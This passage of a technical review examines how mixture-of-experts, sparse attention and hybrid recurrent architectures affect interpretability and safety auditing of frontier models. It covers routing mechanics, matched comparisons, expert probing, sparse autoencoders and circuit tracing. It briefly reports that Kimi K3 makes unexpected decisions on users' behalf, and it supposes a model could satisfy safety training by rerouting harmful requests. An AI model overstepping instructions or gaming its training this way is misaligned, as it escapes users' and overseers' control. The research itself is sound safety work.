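# Safety consequences of mixture-of-experts, sparse attention and hybrid architectures in frontier models

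## How these designs differ from a dense transformer

Large language models are neural networks that predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For several years nearly all of them were dense transformers, which use all of their weights on every token and let each token attend to every earlier one. Most research on the safety of language models was developed around that design. Many of the strongest models now differ from it. Some store far more weights than they use on any one token, some attend to only part of the preceding text, and some condense that text into a memory of fixed size. The shift is clearest among open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights for anyone to download, especially those from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team.

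Developers adopted these designs mainly to make a model of a given quality cheaper to train and run. The designs may also affect how well researchers can inspect a model, remove knowledge from it, predict its failures or follow its written reasoning. Any such effect depends on what each design removes from the dense transformer.

### The dense transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. In Qwen3.8, a large model from August 2026, the vector has 8,192 entries, according to Qwen's model card. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (92 in Qwen3.8). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so later layers work on a running total. Researchers call this total the residual stream, and much of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, consists of reading it or adding to it. After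 the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer that receives the vector x does this:

h = x + Attention(x and the earlier tokens)

x′ = h + FFN(h)

Attention moves information from one token to another. The layer computes a query q from the current token's vector, and a key k and a value v from the vector of every token up to and including the current one. A high dot product between the query and some token's key means that this token is relevant now. A softmax function turns these products into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

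aⱼ = softmax(q · kⱼ / √d)

Attention = Σ aⱼ vⱼ

Here j runs over the tokens and d is the dimension of a key vector. Real layers run many of these computations in parallel, as separate "heads".

The feed-forward network processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers (the neurons), applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. This network has more parameters than any other part of a transformer, as *Mixture of Sparse Attention* (2025) notes, so designers who want to use fewer parameters start here.

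When a model generates text, the keys and values of earlier tokens never change. Serving software therefore computes them once and stores them in the KV cache, which attention reads for each new token. Each attention layer stores one key vector and one value vector per token for every key-value head. Qwen3.8's attention layers have four such heads, and each vector has 256 numbers, so each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token. If all 92 of the model's layers were attention layers of this kind, a conversation that filled its native context of 262,144 tokens would need about 99 gigabytes of cache at 16 bits per number. Only 23 of them are, so the cache takes about 25 gigabytes.

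A dense transformer's cache uses memory, but it keeps a separate entry for every token in the context, so any later token can attend to any earlier one. The model may still fail to use an earlier sentence, even though that sentence is always available.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer leaves attention as it was and replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones. Each is an expert with its own weights, and each token goes through only a few. A small learned function, the router, makes the choice. It holds one vector wᵢ for each expert and scores expert i by a dot product with the token's vector:

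sᵢ = wᵢ · h

The layer picks the k experts with the highest scores, runs only those, and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h), summed over the k chosen experts

Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its router weight, which the layer computes from the scores. The layer adds the sum y to the residual stream in place of the feed-forward network's output. Older designs compute the router weights with a softmax, so raising one expert's score lowers the other experts' weights. Newer models often use a sigmoid instead, which maps each score independently to a value between 0 and 1. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the developer's report on its M2 models, gives smoother routing during training as the reason for using the sigmoid, since several experts can score highly at once.

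A toy layer with four experts, k = 2 and vectors of just two numbers is small enough to work through by hand. Say a token arrives with h = (2, 1), and the four router vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0.5). The scores come out as 2, 1, −1 and 0.5, so experts 1 and 2 win. A softmax over their two scores gives router weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 computes (1, 0) and expert 2 computes (0, 2), the layer's output is

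0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (0.73, 0.54)

and the residual stream becomes (2.73, 1.54). Experts 3 and 4 never ran. Their weights occupied memory and had no effect on this token at this layer.

A small change in h can abruptly change which experts are used. If expert 4's score had slightly exceeded expert 2's, expert 2 would have dropped out of the sum and expert 4 would have entered it with a weight well above zero. The model makes this choice for every token in every mixture-of-experts layer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 92 such layers and picks 16 of 896 experts in each, so it makes 1,472 picks per token.

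Routers need load balancing during training to keep tokens spread across the experts. Without it, an expert that happens to receive more tokens early on improves faster, scores higher and receives still more, while the others hardly learn. An uneven load also wastes hardware, because the experts sit on different chips and the busiest chip holds up the rest. One balancing method adds a penalty for uneven use to the training loss. Another adds a correction term, or bias, to each expert's score when the layer picks experts, but not when it weights their outputs. Training lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. DeepSeek-V4 has such an expert bias, according to NVIDIA's software documentation page *DeepSeek V4*. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's launch page for K3, describes a third method, which derives the allocation directly from the quantiles of the router scores.

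In the toy layer, suppose that expert 2 had too much traffic during training and carries a correction of −0.3, while expert 4 had too little and carries +0.3. The scores used for selection are now 2, 0.7, −1 and 0.8, so expert 4 replaces expert 2. The router weights still come from the uncorrected scores, 2 and 0.5, and are 0.82 and 0.18. If expert 4 computes (0, −2), the layer's output changes from (0.73, 0.54) to (0.82, −0.36). The token and the router vectors are the same as before, and only the traffic correction changed which expert was selected. Anyone interpreting which expert handles which token has to account for this correction.

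Most current designs also limit how much of the computation depends on the router. A shared expert processes every token, whatever the router's scores, so it can handle widely useful computation that each routed expert would otherwise have to learn. Qwen3.8 picks 10 of 512 experts for each token and adds one shared expert. K3 adds two, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reports from the model's published configuration, and its one remaining layer is an ordinary dense layer with no router. DeepSeek-V4 replaces the learned router in its first few layers with a fixed table, so in those layers a given token always goes to the same experts, whatever the sentence. Attention runs for every token in all of these models. A behaviour that depends on attention or on a shared expert would therefore not disappear merely because tokens were routed to different experts.

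### Sparse attention, recurrent layers and hybrid models

Mixture-of-experts concerns the weights. The other departures concern the context, and a developer can combine them with experts or not.

In sparse attention, a selection step picks some of the earlier tokens, or blocks of them, for each new token, and the layer computes attention over only those. A simple variant, the sliding window, always selects the most recent tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, some of DeepSeek-V4's layers first merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens into one and then select among the merged entries. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry, 128 according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and attend to all the merged entries. Entries that are not selected stay in the cache and may be selected for a later token, but they do not affect that layer's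 attention for the current token.

A recurrent layer replaces the growing cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that it updates at every token by a learned rule. These layers, which include Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, descend from research on linear attention and on state-space models. According to Qwen3.8's published dimensions, each of its recurrent layers has 128 heads, each with a state of 128 by 128 numbers, for a total of about 2.1 million. One of the model's attention layers stores that many numbers for 1,024 tokens. Beyond that length, the recurrent state is smaller than the cache would be, and at 262,144 tokens it is 256 times smaller. The recurrent layer therefore can't keep everything a cache would, and its update rule determines what it keeps.

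Hybrid models alternate recurrent layers with full-attention layers. Qwen3.8 repeats a block of three recurrent layers and one full-attention layer 23 times. K3 follows almost the same pattern, with full attention in every fourth layer and also in the last. The full-attention layers keep a complete cache, so the model can still look up an exact earlier passage, but only in about a quarter of its layers. "Hybrid" also has other meanings, which can cause confusion. DeepSeek's report uses it for the alternation of two kinds of attention, neither of which is recurrent. IT Brief New Zealand's *Alibaba launches Qwen3, open-source AI for global developers* uses "hybrid reasoning" for models that can answer either directly or after written deliberation, a meaning unrelated to layers.

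### What current models use

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 recurrent layers, 24 full-attention layers and 104 billion active parameters, which are the weights used to process one token. The figures below for MiniMax M2 come from Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. MiniMax (2026) gives the size of M4, its newest flagship, and TrustList's directory entry, *MiniMax M4* (2026), adds that all 68 of the model's attention layers are sparse. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the newest Qwen flagship, and *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (TechNode, 2026) describes a small model of the same generation. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano is the example of a model built on Mamba layers.

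| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | How it reads earlier tokens | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion (3.7%) | Hybrid: 69 recurrent layers, 24 with full attention | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion (3.1%) | Compressed cache in all 61 layers, with sparse selection in about half | Yes |
| MiniMax M2 (October 2025) | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion (4.3%) | Full attention in all 62 layers | Yes |
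| MiniMax M4 (December 2026) | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion (2.4%) | Sparse attention in all 68 layers | Promised |
| Qwen3.8 (August 2026) | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion (4.0%) | Hybrid: 69 recurrent layers, 23 with full attention | Yes |
| Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | 2.4 trillion, plus 328 billion in lookup tables | 71 billion (3.0%) | Recurrent layers and sparse attention | No |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B (December 2026) | 35 billion | about 3 billion (9%) | Recurrent layers and sparse attention | Yes |
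| Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025) | about 30 billion | about 3 billion (10%) | Hybrid: mostly Mamba-2 layers, a few with full attention | Yes |

All eight models use experts, and the very large ones activate between 2 and 5 percent of their weights per token. The developers have not settled on one approach to attention. MiniMax tried mixing sliding-window and full attention for M2 and then went back to full attention everywhere, but its M4 has no full attention. Qwen4-Max combines all three departures from the dense transformer. It also has 328 billion "n-gram" parameters, which Deutscher describes as a kind of cache for the results of often-repeated calculations. These parameters belong to neither the attention nor the feed-forward network, the two parts into which transformers have traditionally been divided.

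Without public weights, nobody outside the company can trace a model's routing or read its recurrent state. Stan (2026) points out in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba disclosed the model's size but withheld its weights, a break with earlier Qwen flagships. MiniMax says it will release M4's weights once internal and third-party safety evaluations are complete.

The leading American developers disclose less about their flagships. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro calls the model a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer but gives no parameter counts. OpenAI declined to state even GPT-4's size in its 2023 report on the model, but in 2025 it published the full design of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight mixture-of-experts models. Anthropic's system cards through 2025 did not give Claude's size or architecture. Outsiders therefore cannot confidently sort these flagships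 into dense and sparse, or use them as the dense side of a comparison.

### Separating architecture from training

Comparing models from different companies doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because their training differs too. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model refuses 70 percent of a set of harmful requests and another company's dense model refuses 90 percent. The router could explain the 20-point gap, but so could a difference in the text the companies collected, their guidelines for what to refuse, the effort they spent on safety training, or the customers they tuned their models for.

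Moonshot, for example, warns on K3's launch page of "excessive proactiveness": when instructions are ambiguous or small problems arise, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Moonshot attributes this to training that put particular weight on long and difficult tasks. If an outside tester found that K3 overstepped its instructions more often than a dense model did, they might well blame K3's recurrent layers, which could plausibly lose track of an instruction given long before. That would be a mistake if Moonshot's diagnosis is right. Comparing more models would not rule out this mistake, because the open models with experts and recurrent layers are mostly recent, mostly Chinese and mostly trained for long agent tasks.

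Researchers can isolate the effect of a design with a matched comparison. They train two models on the same data in the same order, with the same vocabulary and safety training, and change only the design in question. They repeat this with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting weights and the shuffling of the data, because even two runs of an identical recipe differ a little. If the two designs differ by more than runs of the same design do, researchers can attribute the difference to the design.

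A dense model can match a mixture-of-experts model in active parameters or in total parameters, but not both. A dense model with equal active parameters does similar computation per token but has far less capacity to store information. One with equal total parameters has the same capacity but does much more computation per token. If a mixture-of-experts model memorised more private data than a dense model with equal active parameters, its extra capacity would be enough to explain the difference. To show that routing itself was responsible, researchers would also need to compare it with a dense model with equal total parameters.

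In *Does the Mixer Matter?*, Kirouane (2026) made an unusually careful comparison of the first kind with very small Greek-English models. Every model trained on 3 billion tokens, and the main comparisons used three paired seeds. Replacing a hybrid's dense feed-forward networks with 16 routed experts and a shared one raised total parameters to 419 million but barely changed active parameters, from 121.5 million to 121.6 million. Loss on unseen text fell at every seed, by 0.079 nats per token in Greek and 0.112 in English. This made the correct next token about 8 percent more probable in Greek and 12 percent in English, as a geometric average. Kirouane attributes the gain to the added storage, and expressly not to sparsity at a fixed total size.

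Replacing attention with recurrent layers changed the loss much less, by 0.01 to 0.02 nats for most of the variants. With three recurrent layers to each attention layer, the hybrid beat the pure attention model at some seeds and lost to it at others, in both languages, so a single run could have favored either model by chance. "Recurrent layer", like "mixture-of-experts", covers several design choices, and these confounded another of Kirouane's comparisons, between two kinds of recurrent layer. The variant with Kimi Delta Attention did better, but changing the function that gates the layer's output, a detail that most descriptions of these models omit, shifted the loss by as much as the whole difference between the two kinds.

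These models are thousands of times smaller than K3, and Kirouane measured how well they predict text, not whether they refuse requests or resist jailbreaks. MiniMax ran matched tests at a more realistic scale, though these also measured only capability. In one that Raschka describes, both models had 17.8 billion total and 2 billion active parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One used 2 of 32 large experts, which allows 496 combinations per layer, and the other used 8 of 128 small ones, which allows about 1.4 trillion. The finer division raised the score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, from 19.6 to 24.1, but barely changed scores on several tests of general knowledge. In MiniMax's comparison of attention types, full attention and the sliding-window mix tied at 99 on two retrieval tasks with 32,000 tokens of context. On a word-counting task with 128,000 tokens, full attention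 scored 90 and the sliding-window mix scored 72. A large architectural effect can therefore fail to show up on a test that is too short.

For safety questions researchers mostly have to make do with finished models that come close to matching:

- Qwen3 appeared in 2025 as six dense models of up to 32 billion parameters and two mixture-of-experts models. The smaller of these has 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, so the dense 32-billion model nearly matches it in total size and the dense 4-billion model nearly matches it in active size. The safer pairing is the less obvious one. Qwen put the 32-billion model through its full sequence of reinforcement learning, and trained the 4-billion model and the small mixture-of-experts model largely by imitation of bigger Qwen models. The pair that matches in total size therefore differs in just the stage of training that shapes refusals.
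- OLMo and OLMoE come from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes data and code along with the weights. OLMoE has about 7 billion total and 1 billion active parameters, and a dense OLMo with 1 billion parameters is its natural partner. The two did not train on the same text, and OLMoE saw more of it. Here at least anyone can look up what the differences are.
- For recurrent layers the closest set dates from 2024, when NVIDIA researchers trained a transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same data. None of them is a mixture-of-experts model, and none went through the safety training that a current chat model receives.

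Even when models are otherwise perfectly matched, the same safety training may affect different architectures differently. For instance, a mixture-of-experts model might satisfy the training objective by routing harmful requests to other experts. This would still be an effect of the architecture, but it would appear only after safety training, so a comparison of models fresh from pretraining would miss it.

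Researchers can also alter one part of a single model. They switch off an expert, force a token onto another route or blank out a recurrent state, and observe what changes. Because the data and training are identical, this gives the cleanest evidence available on the largest models, for which nobody is going to pay to train a dense equivalent. It shows that a behaviour in the model depends on the altered component, but not that a dense model with the same training would have behaved any better.

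## Whether experts are easier to interpret than dense layers

Switching off an expert can show that it affects a model's behaviour, but not what it computes. To find that out, researchers have to read its activations, the numbers its neurons produce. This has been hard in dense transformers because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. An expert processes only some of the tokens, so each of its neurons may respond to fewer unrelated things. The evidence mostly supports this for individual neurons, but it does not support treating a whole expert as a unit with one describable function.

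### Superposition, and why routing might reduce it

In interpretability research, a feature is a property that a network represents, such as "this text is French" or "a bracket is open". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. A layer with m neurons can have at most m directions at right angles to each other, and language has far more features than that. Networks can represent more features by using directions that are not quite at right angles. This is called superposition, and it makes the features interfere with each other.

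In superposition, two neurons can represent three features, for example by using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of the neurons' values with (1, 0) then measures the first feature. It is 1 when only the first feature is present. When only the second is present, it is −0.5, which a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero corrects to 0. When both are present, it is 0.5, half the correct value. Superposition therefore works well as long as features rarely occur together. But the first neuron's value changes with all three features, which makes it polysemantic, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to only one human-recognisable concept.

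Routing could reduce superposition in two ways. Features that different experts handle share no neurons, so they cannot interfere inside the experts. Routing also makes it practical to dedicate a neuron to a single rare feature, because the neuron uses computation only on the tokens the router sends to its expert, rather than on every token as in a dense layer.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the idea on toy autoencoders, networks that squeeze their input through a few hidden dimensions and try to reproduce it. The input was a list of 100 synthetic features, each zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The researchers therefore knew the true features, which nobody knows for a language model. The dense network had 20 hidden dimensions. The mixture-of-experts networks divided the same total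 into 4 experts with 5 dimensions each, 10 with 2, or 20 with 1, and a router chose 1, 2 or 5 experts for each input.

The measure was the number of features per hidden dimension, and a value above one means superposition. The dense network had the highest value at every feature density, and the value fell as the number of experts rose. In a smaller example with six dimensions in total, any feature in the dense network could interfere with any other, while features in different experts did not interfere.

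The dense network also reproduced its input more accurately throughout, although the gap narrowed with more experts. The experts were clearer partly because they stored less. Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" as shorthand for low superposition, but low superposition does not guarantee monosemantic neurons. Features at right angles may still each span several neurons, which are then polysemantic. The networks had no attention and copied independent random numbers instead of predicting text as a language model does. The researchers say it is uncertain whether the results transfer to real models.

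### Probing the neurons of real models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in six mixture-of-experts and six dense language models. They used a k-neuron probe, a classifier that tries to detect a concept from only k neurons. For a concept such as "this token is part of a LaTeX superscript", it works like this:

1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half inside superscripts and half outside, and run the model on them in context. When probing an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sent to it.
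2. Record the value of every neuron in the layer or expert for each token.
3. For each neuron, subtract its average on the tokens outside superscripts from its average on those inside. Keep the k neurons with the largest difference in either direction.
4. Train a logistic regression, which adds up its inputs with learned weights, to recognise superscripts from those k values. Use three quarters of the tokens.
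5. Score it on the rest by F1, which combines the share of the probe's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect probe scores 1.

Herbst and colleagues repeated this for k from 1 to 64. If a probe using one neuron scores nearly as well as a probe using 64, that neuron is more or less dedicated to the concept. If the score climbs steadily with k, the model spreads the concept over many neurons. They tested 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, program code and surface features of text, such as capitals and digits. For each concept, they probed every layer and every expert and reported the best score.

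Expert neurons often came close to their best score at k = 1, where the dense models lagged furthest behind. Mixtral, which picks 2 of 8 experts, beat its dense counterparts, but its neurons were less clean than those of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which picks 8 of 128. To check whether storage capacity alone explained the advantage, the researchers compared OLMoE with a dense OLMo of about the same total size, and OLMoE still did clearly better. This is the right kind of check, although the two models were trained on different text.

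However, the method favours the experts in two ways. The first is that it searches for the best component, and the mixture-of-experts models have more components to search. The best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, while the dense Qwen3-4B has 36 layers. Even in the OLMo comparison, OLMoE has about three times as many neurons as the dense model. The result shows that a mixture-of-experts model has a clean neuron somewhere for most of these concepts, but it is little evidence of what a typical expert neuron is like.

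The other is the filter in the first step. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives one token in 16, so about 310 of the 5,000 remain, and the probe's score is based on fewer than 80 of those. The remaining tokens may also be mostly of one kind. If the router sent an expert tokens that were 95 percent superscripts, a probe that always answered yes would score 0.97 because of the routing, whatever the expert's neurons did.

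A separate result agrees with the probe results but suggests a different cause. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for neurons that respond to one particular pair of words. They sampled 1,500 pairs and checked whether the best-matching neuron responded most strongly to that pair. This happened for close to 0 percent of pairs in a dense model and 20.1 percent in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the difference to the far larger number of neurons in mixture-of-experts models. They also found that dense neurons are easier to interpret than their reputation suggests. The inputs that activated a dense neuron most strongly were about as coherent as those for features that researchers extract with extra training, and unrelated inputs appeared mainly at weaker activations.

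### What the router sends to an expert

Neurons that are easy to interpret would help most if the experts they make up were easy to interpret too. In a model with a few thousand experts, researchers could then label those experts instead of millions of neurons.

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than in broad subjects or particular words. For every expert in several layers of three models, they collected the passages on which the expert changed the residual stream most and asked a language model to describe the expert's role in one sentence. A second language model then used the description to tell 10 passages on which the expert was active from 10 on which other experts were active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on this test. For example, one expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography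 of Iran.

They also wrote prompts on which an expert should promote a certain word, according to its label. In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to that word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so this shows little more than that the router picked the expert. On prompts written for other experts, the router left it out 80 percent of the time, slightly less often than the 87.5 percent expected by chance. The labels seem to help predict when an expert runs, but they don't establish that it has no other role.

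Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, investigated the other roles with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, to pull apart features in superposition. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z, almost all of it zeros, and then rebuilds x from the list:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

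TopK keeps the few largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and the offsets b and c to make x̂ as close to x as possible. For OLMoE, z has 32,768 entries, of which at most 32 can be nonzero for any token. Because so few can be nonzero at once, each entry tends to respond to something specific. Researchers identify what that is by reading the passages where the entry is largest, and they treat the entry as a feature.

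These features predict routing fairly well. In a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, classifiers given the features scored an F1 of 0.73 at predicting whether the router would pick an expert, compared with 0.30 when predicting from the current token alone. Lasy and colleagues then took the 20 features that most favoured each expert's selection, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject should have all 20 in one cluster. The 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, while random assignment would give about 16.6. One expert handled both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, and another both medical conditions and electronic components. Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialisation.

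The exact counts are less reliable than the examples. With 50 clusters, a broad subject such as medicine could easily span several, so an expert with a count above one may still have related roles. The procedure also assigned each feature to at most one expert, which may have split up families of related features. The counts come from only one late layer in each of two small models.

There are still good reasons to expect experts to mix subjects. A layer has far fewer experts than language has subjects, so experts have to handle several each. Preprocessor directives and herbs seldom appear in the same text, so they can share an expert with little interference, just as features that rarely co-occur can share neurons. Load balancing may add to the mixing, because when a training batch covers only a few subjects, the balancing penalty pushes tokens from one subject onto many experts. But OLMoE's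 batches held 4 million tokens, which should cover many subjects, and its experts were about as mixed as those of gpt-oss-20b.

### How the findings fit together

An expert can process unrelated kinds of token and still have fairly monosemantic neurons. For example, the router can send it both preprocessor directives and herbs, with a separate group of neurons responding to each. Lasy and colleagues use this point to reconcile their result with the toy autoencoders, because the toy study measured how an expert represents the features it receives, while they measured which features it receives.

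Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found much the same arrangement in six models. They gave each neuron an importance score for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. The score combines the neuron's activation, the router weight of its expert and the size of what the neuron writes to the output. They compared the highest-scoring 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 percent.

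For any one domain, 13 to 23 percent of experts had a disproportionate share of the specialised neurons, and together these experts contained 66 to 83 percent of the neurons exclusive to that domain. The router also sent them more tokens from that domain than from others. But the same experts contained neurons for other domains too, so an expert can specialise in medicine, for example, and still contribute substantially to other domains.

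This limits what researchers can learn or achieve by intervening on a whole expert. Deleting an expert to remove a dangerous skill may also remove unrelated skills it holds. Likewise, experts that researchers link to refusal take part in refusing but may also do other things.

### Where they conflict

The studies disagree about whether a short label can describe an expert. Lasy and colleagues reran the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues under a stricter test and got mean scores of 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, far below the original 0.8. The original test used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so a scorer that always answered "active" would get 0.67. In the stricter test, only 15 percent of passages were active, and the same scorer would get 0.26. The original test also drew its passages from those on which the expert had its largest effect, and a label can fit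 those passages but miss most of the text the expert ordinarily processes.

Herbst and colleagues report a failure that shows how this happens. The language model labelled an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B as handling philosophical, legal and logical propositions because the sample passages mentioned Socrates and Murphy's law, but the expert responded to explanations and causal reasoning on any topic. The more demanding test is closer to what an auditor would need, and its results support the mixed picture better. RouterInterp's own descriptions, which list many features per expert, scored 0.49 and 0.60, so even these leave much of the routing unexplained.

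Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, report a result that appears to contradict the probes outright. They trained dense and mixture-of-experts models from scratch on the same 10 billion tokens, with nearly equal computation per token. They then examined the 768 numbers that each feed-forward or expert layer adds to the residual stream. For a sample of these numbers, a language model wrote a description from the passages on which the number was largest and tested it on further passages. With r as the average fit of the right description and q as the fit of a description borrowed from another number, the score was

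specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

The dense model scored 0.375 and the mixture-of-experts model 0.268, so by this measure the experts were harder to read.

The results probably differ because the researchers took measurements at different points. The probes used neurons inside an expert, before the expert's second matrix mixes them into its output. Mankash and colleagues examined the experts' outputs after the layer had added them together. Every expert writes to the same 768 numbers, so adding the outputs can erase the separation that routing creates inside the experts. A synthetic task with 32 known hidden causes supports this explanation. The choice of experts carried about 3 nats of information about the cause, out of at most 3.47, but the layer's output mixed the causes.

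When each expert could write only to its own number, the score rose to 0.523, but most of the benefit of using experts disappeared. The restricted model's loss was 2.417 nats per token, compared with 2.22 for the ordinary mixture-of-experts model and 2.452 for the dense one. It also had a quarter fewer parameters than the ordinary mixture. All the readability scores come from one trained model per design, and the experts had just eight neurons each, far fewer than those in commercial models.

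*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) reports another matched comparison, but its result is hard to interpret. The researchers trained a dense and a mixture-of-experts model, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters. They then trained one sparse autoencoder on both models at once and found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 only in the dense model and 910 only in the mixture-of-experts model. They took this as a sign that the mixture-of-experts model has more specialised features. But the 910 were active more often than the shared features, while specialised features would be expected to be active less often, and the researchers had not yet checked what any of them meant.

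Only Mankash and colleagues tested a concept directly relevant to safety. They trained detectors for requests to build explosives on both the dense model and the restricted model, in which each expert writes to its own number. When a detector fired, they added seven stored values meant to push the model towards refusing. The restricted model's next token then began a refusal for 99 of 100 hazardous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones, compared with 2 and 0 for the dense model. The result depends on both detection and steering, and the test left out the ordinary mixture-of-experts model, so it doesn't show whether harmful intent is easier to find in an ordinary expert than in a dense layer. A clean neuron for LaTeX superscripts is only weak evidence about that.

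### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing in practice

Sparse autoencoders work on mixture-of-experts models with little change, because researchers usually train them on the residual stream, which every token has whatever its route. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) released them for all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and all 40 layers of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, alongside sets for five dense models. The autoencoders for the dense models have 16 features for every number in the residual stream. For the mixture-of-experts models, there is also a wider version with 64 features per number, or about 128,000 per layer, to capture finer distinctions.

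The autoencoders that Lasy and colleagues trained on OLMoE left between 0.7 and 22 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer. The ones they used for gpt-oss-20b had 131,072 features and did worst at layer 16, where they missed about a fifth of the variance. At that layer, the raw residual stream activations predicted routing better than the features did. Autoencoders have problems on dense models too. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change from one training run to the next. The largest mixture-of-experts model discussed here has 35 billion parameters, about an eightieth of Kimi K3's total.

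Circuit tracing is harder to transfer. A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one point, while circuit tracing tries to show how some features cause others, and finally the output. For this, researchers replace each feed-forward network with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what the network does to its input. They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the candidate output tokens. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out, the edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

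A = a × w

where a is the activation of s, and w is the effect of one unit of s on t with the model's nonlinear parts frozen as they were on that prompt. In dense Qwen3 models this takes from a few seconds to a minute or two per prompt, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

In a model with a router, freezing the nonlinear parts also freezes the choice of experts, which hides one of the main effects a feature can have, changing which experts run. In the toy layer of the previous section, experts 1 and 2 ran, and expert 2 scored 1 to expert 4's 0.5. Suppose a feature had raised expert 2's score from 0.4 to 1. Without that feature, expert 4 would have run instead. A graph that freezes the choice shows only the feature's small effect on the router weights and omits the switch from expert 4 to expert 2.

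Lasy and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using a routing margin, which is the expert's own score minus the k-th highest score among the other experts. For expert 2 the margin is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and for expert 4 it is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. An expert runs when its margin is positive. Unlike the choice of experts, the margin changes smoothly, so researchers can estimate how much each feature contributed to it. The estimate does not account for how removing a feature can also change which of the other experts has the k-th highest score.

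Training the transcoders is a second difficulty. Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896 experts in each layer, so the average expert sees 1.8 percent of tokens. The OLMoE autoencoders were trained on 100 million tokens. To give the average K3 expert that many, researchers would have to run about 5.6 billion tokens through the model, and they would need over 82,000 transcoders, one for each routed expert. Experts used mainly for rare subjects would need even more text. A single transcoder for a whole layer would avoid this, but it would have to approximate a function that jumps wherever the choice of experts changes.

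The number of possible routes also grows very fast. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives the example of a layer that picks 6 of 64 experts, which allows about 75 million combinations. Sixteen such layers would allow about 10 to the power of 126. This is a bigger problem for generalising across prompts than for explaining a single prompt, since each token takes only one route. A circuit that explains one harmful answer may run through experts that a reworded request never reaches, so researchers have to trace many wordings before they can call it the model's mechanism. In hybrid models the graph also has to pass through recurrent layers, which raise separate problems.

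If expert neurons are cleaner, researchers may be able to interpret them directly, without transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B, a dense model, and added a small trained correction. This matched the original model's predictions more closely than using transcoders did. In Gemma 3 27B, also dense, they built an attribution graph directly from neurons and found some that respond to distress and apology. An expert's neurons can be read even when few tokens reach it, so using neurons directly avoids the shortage of training data, but it doesn't solve the problem of the discrete choice of experts.

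## Where refusal is located in a mixture-of-experts model

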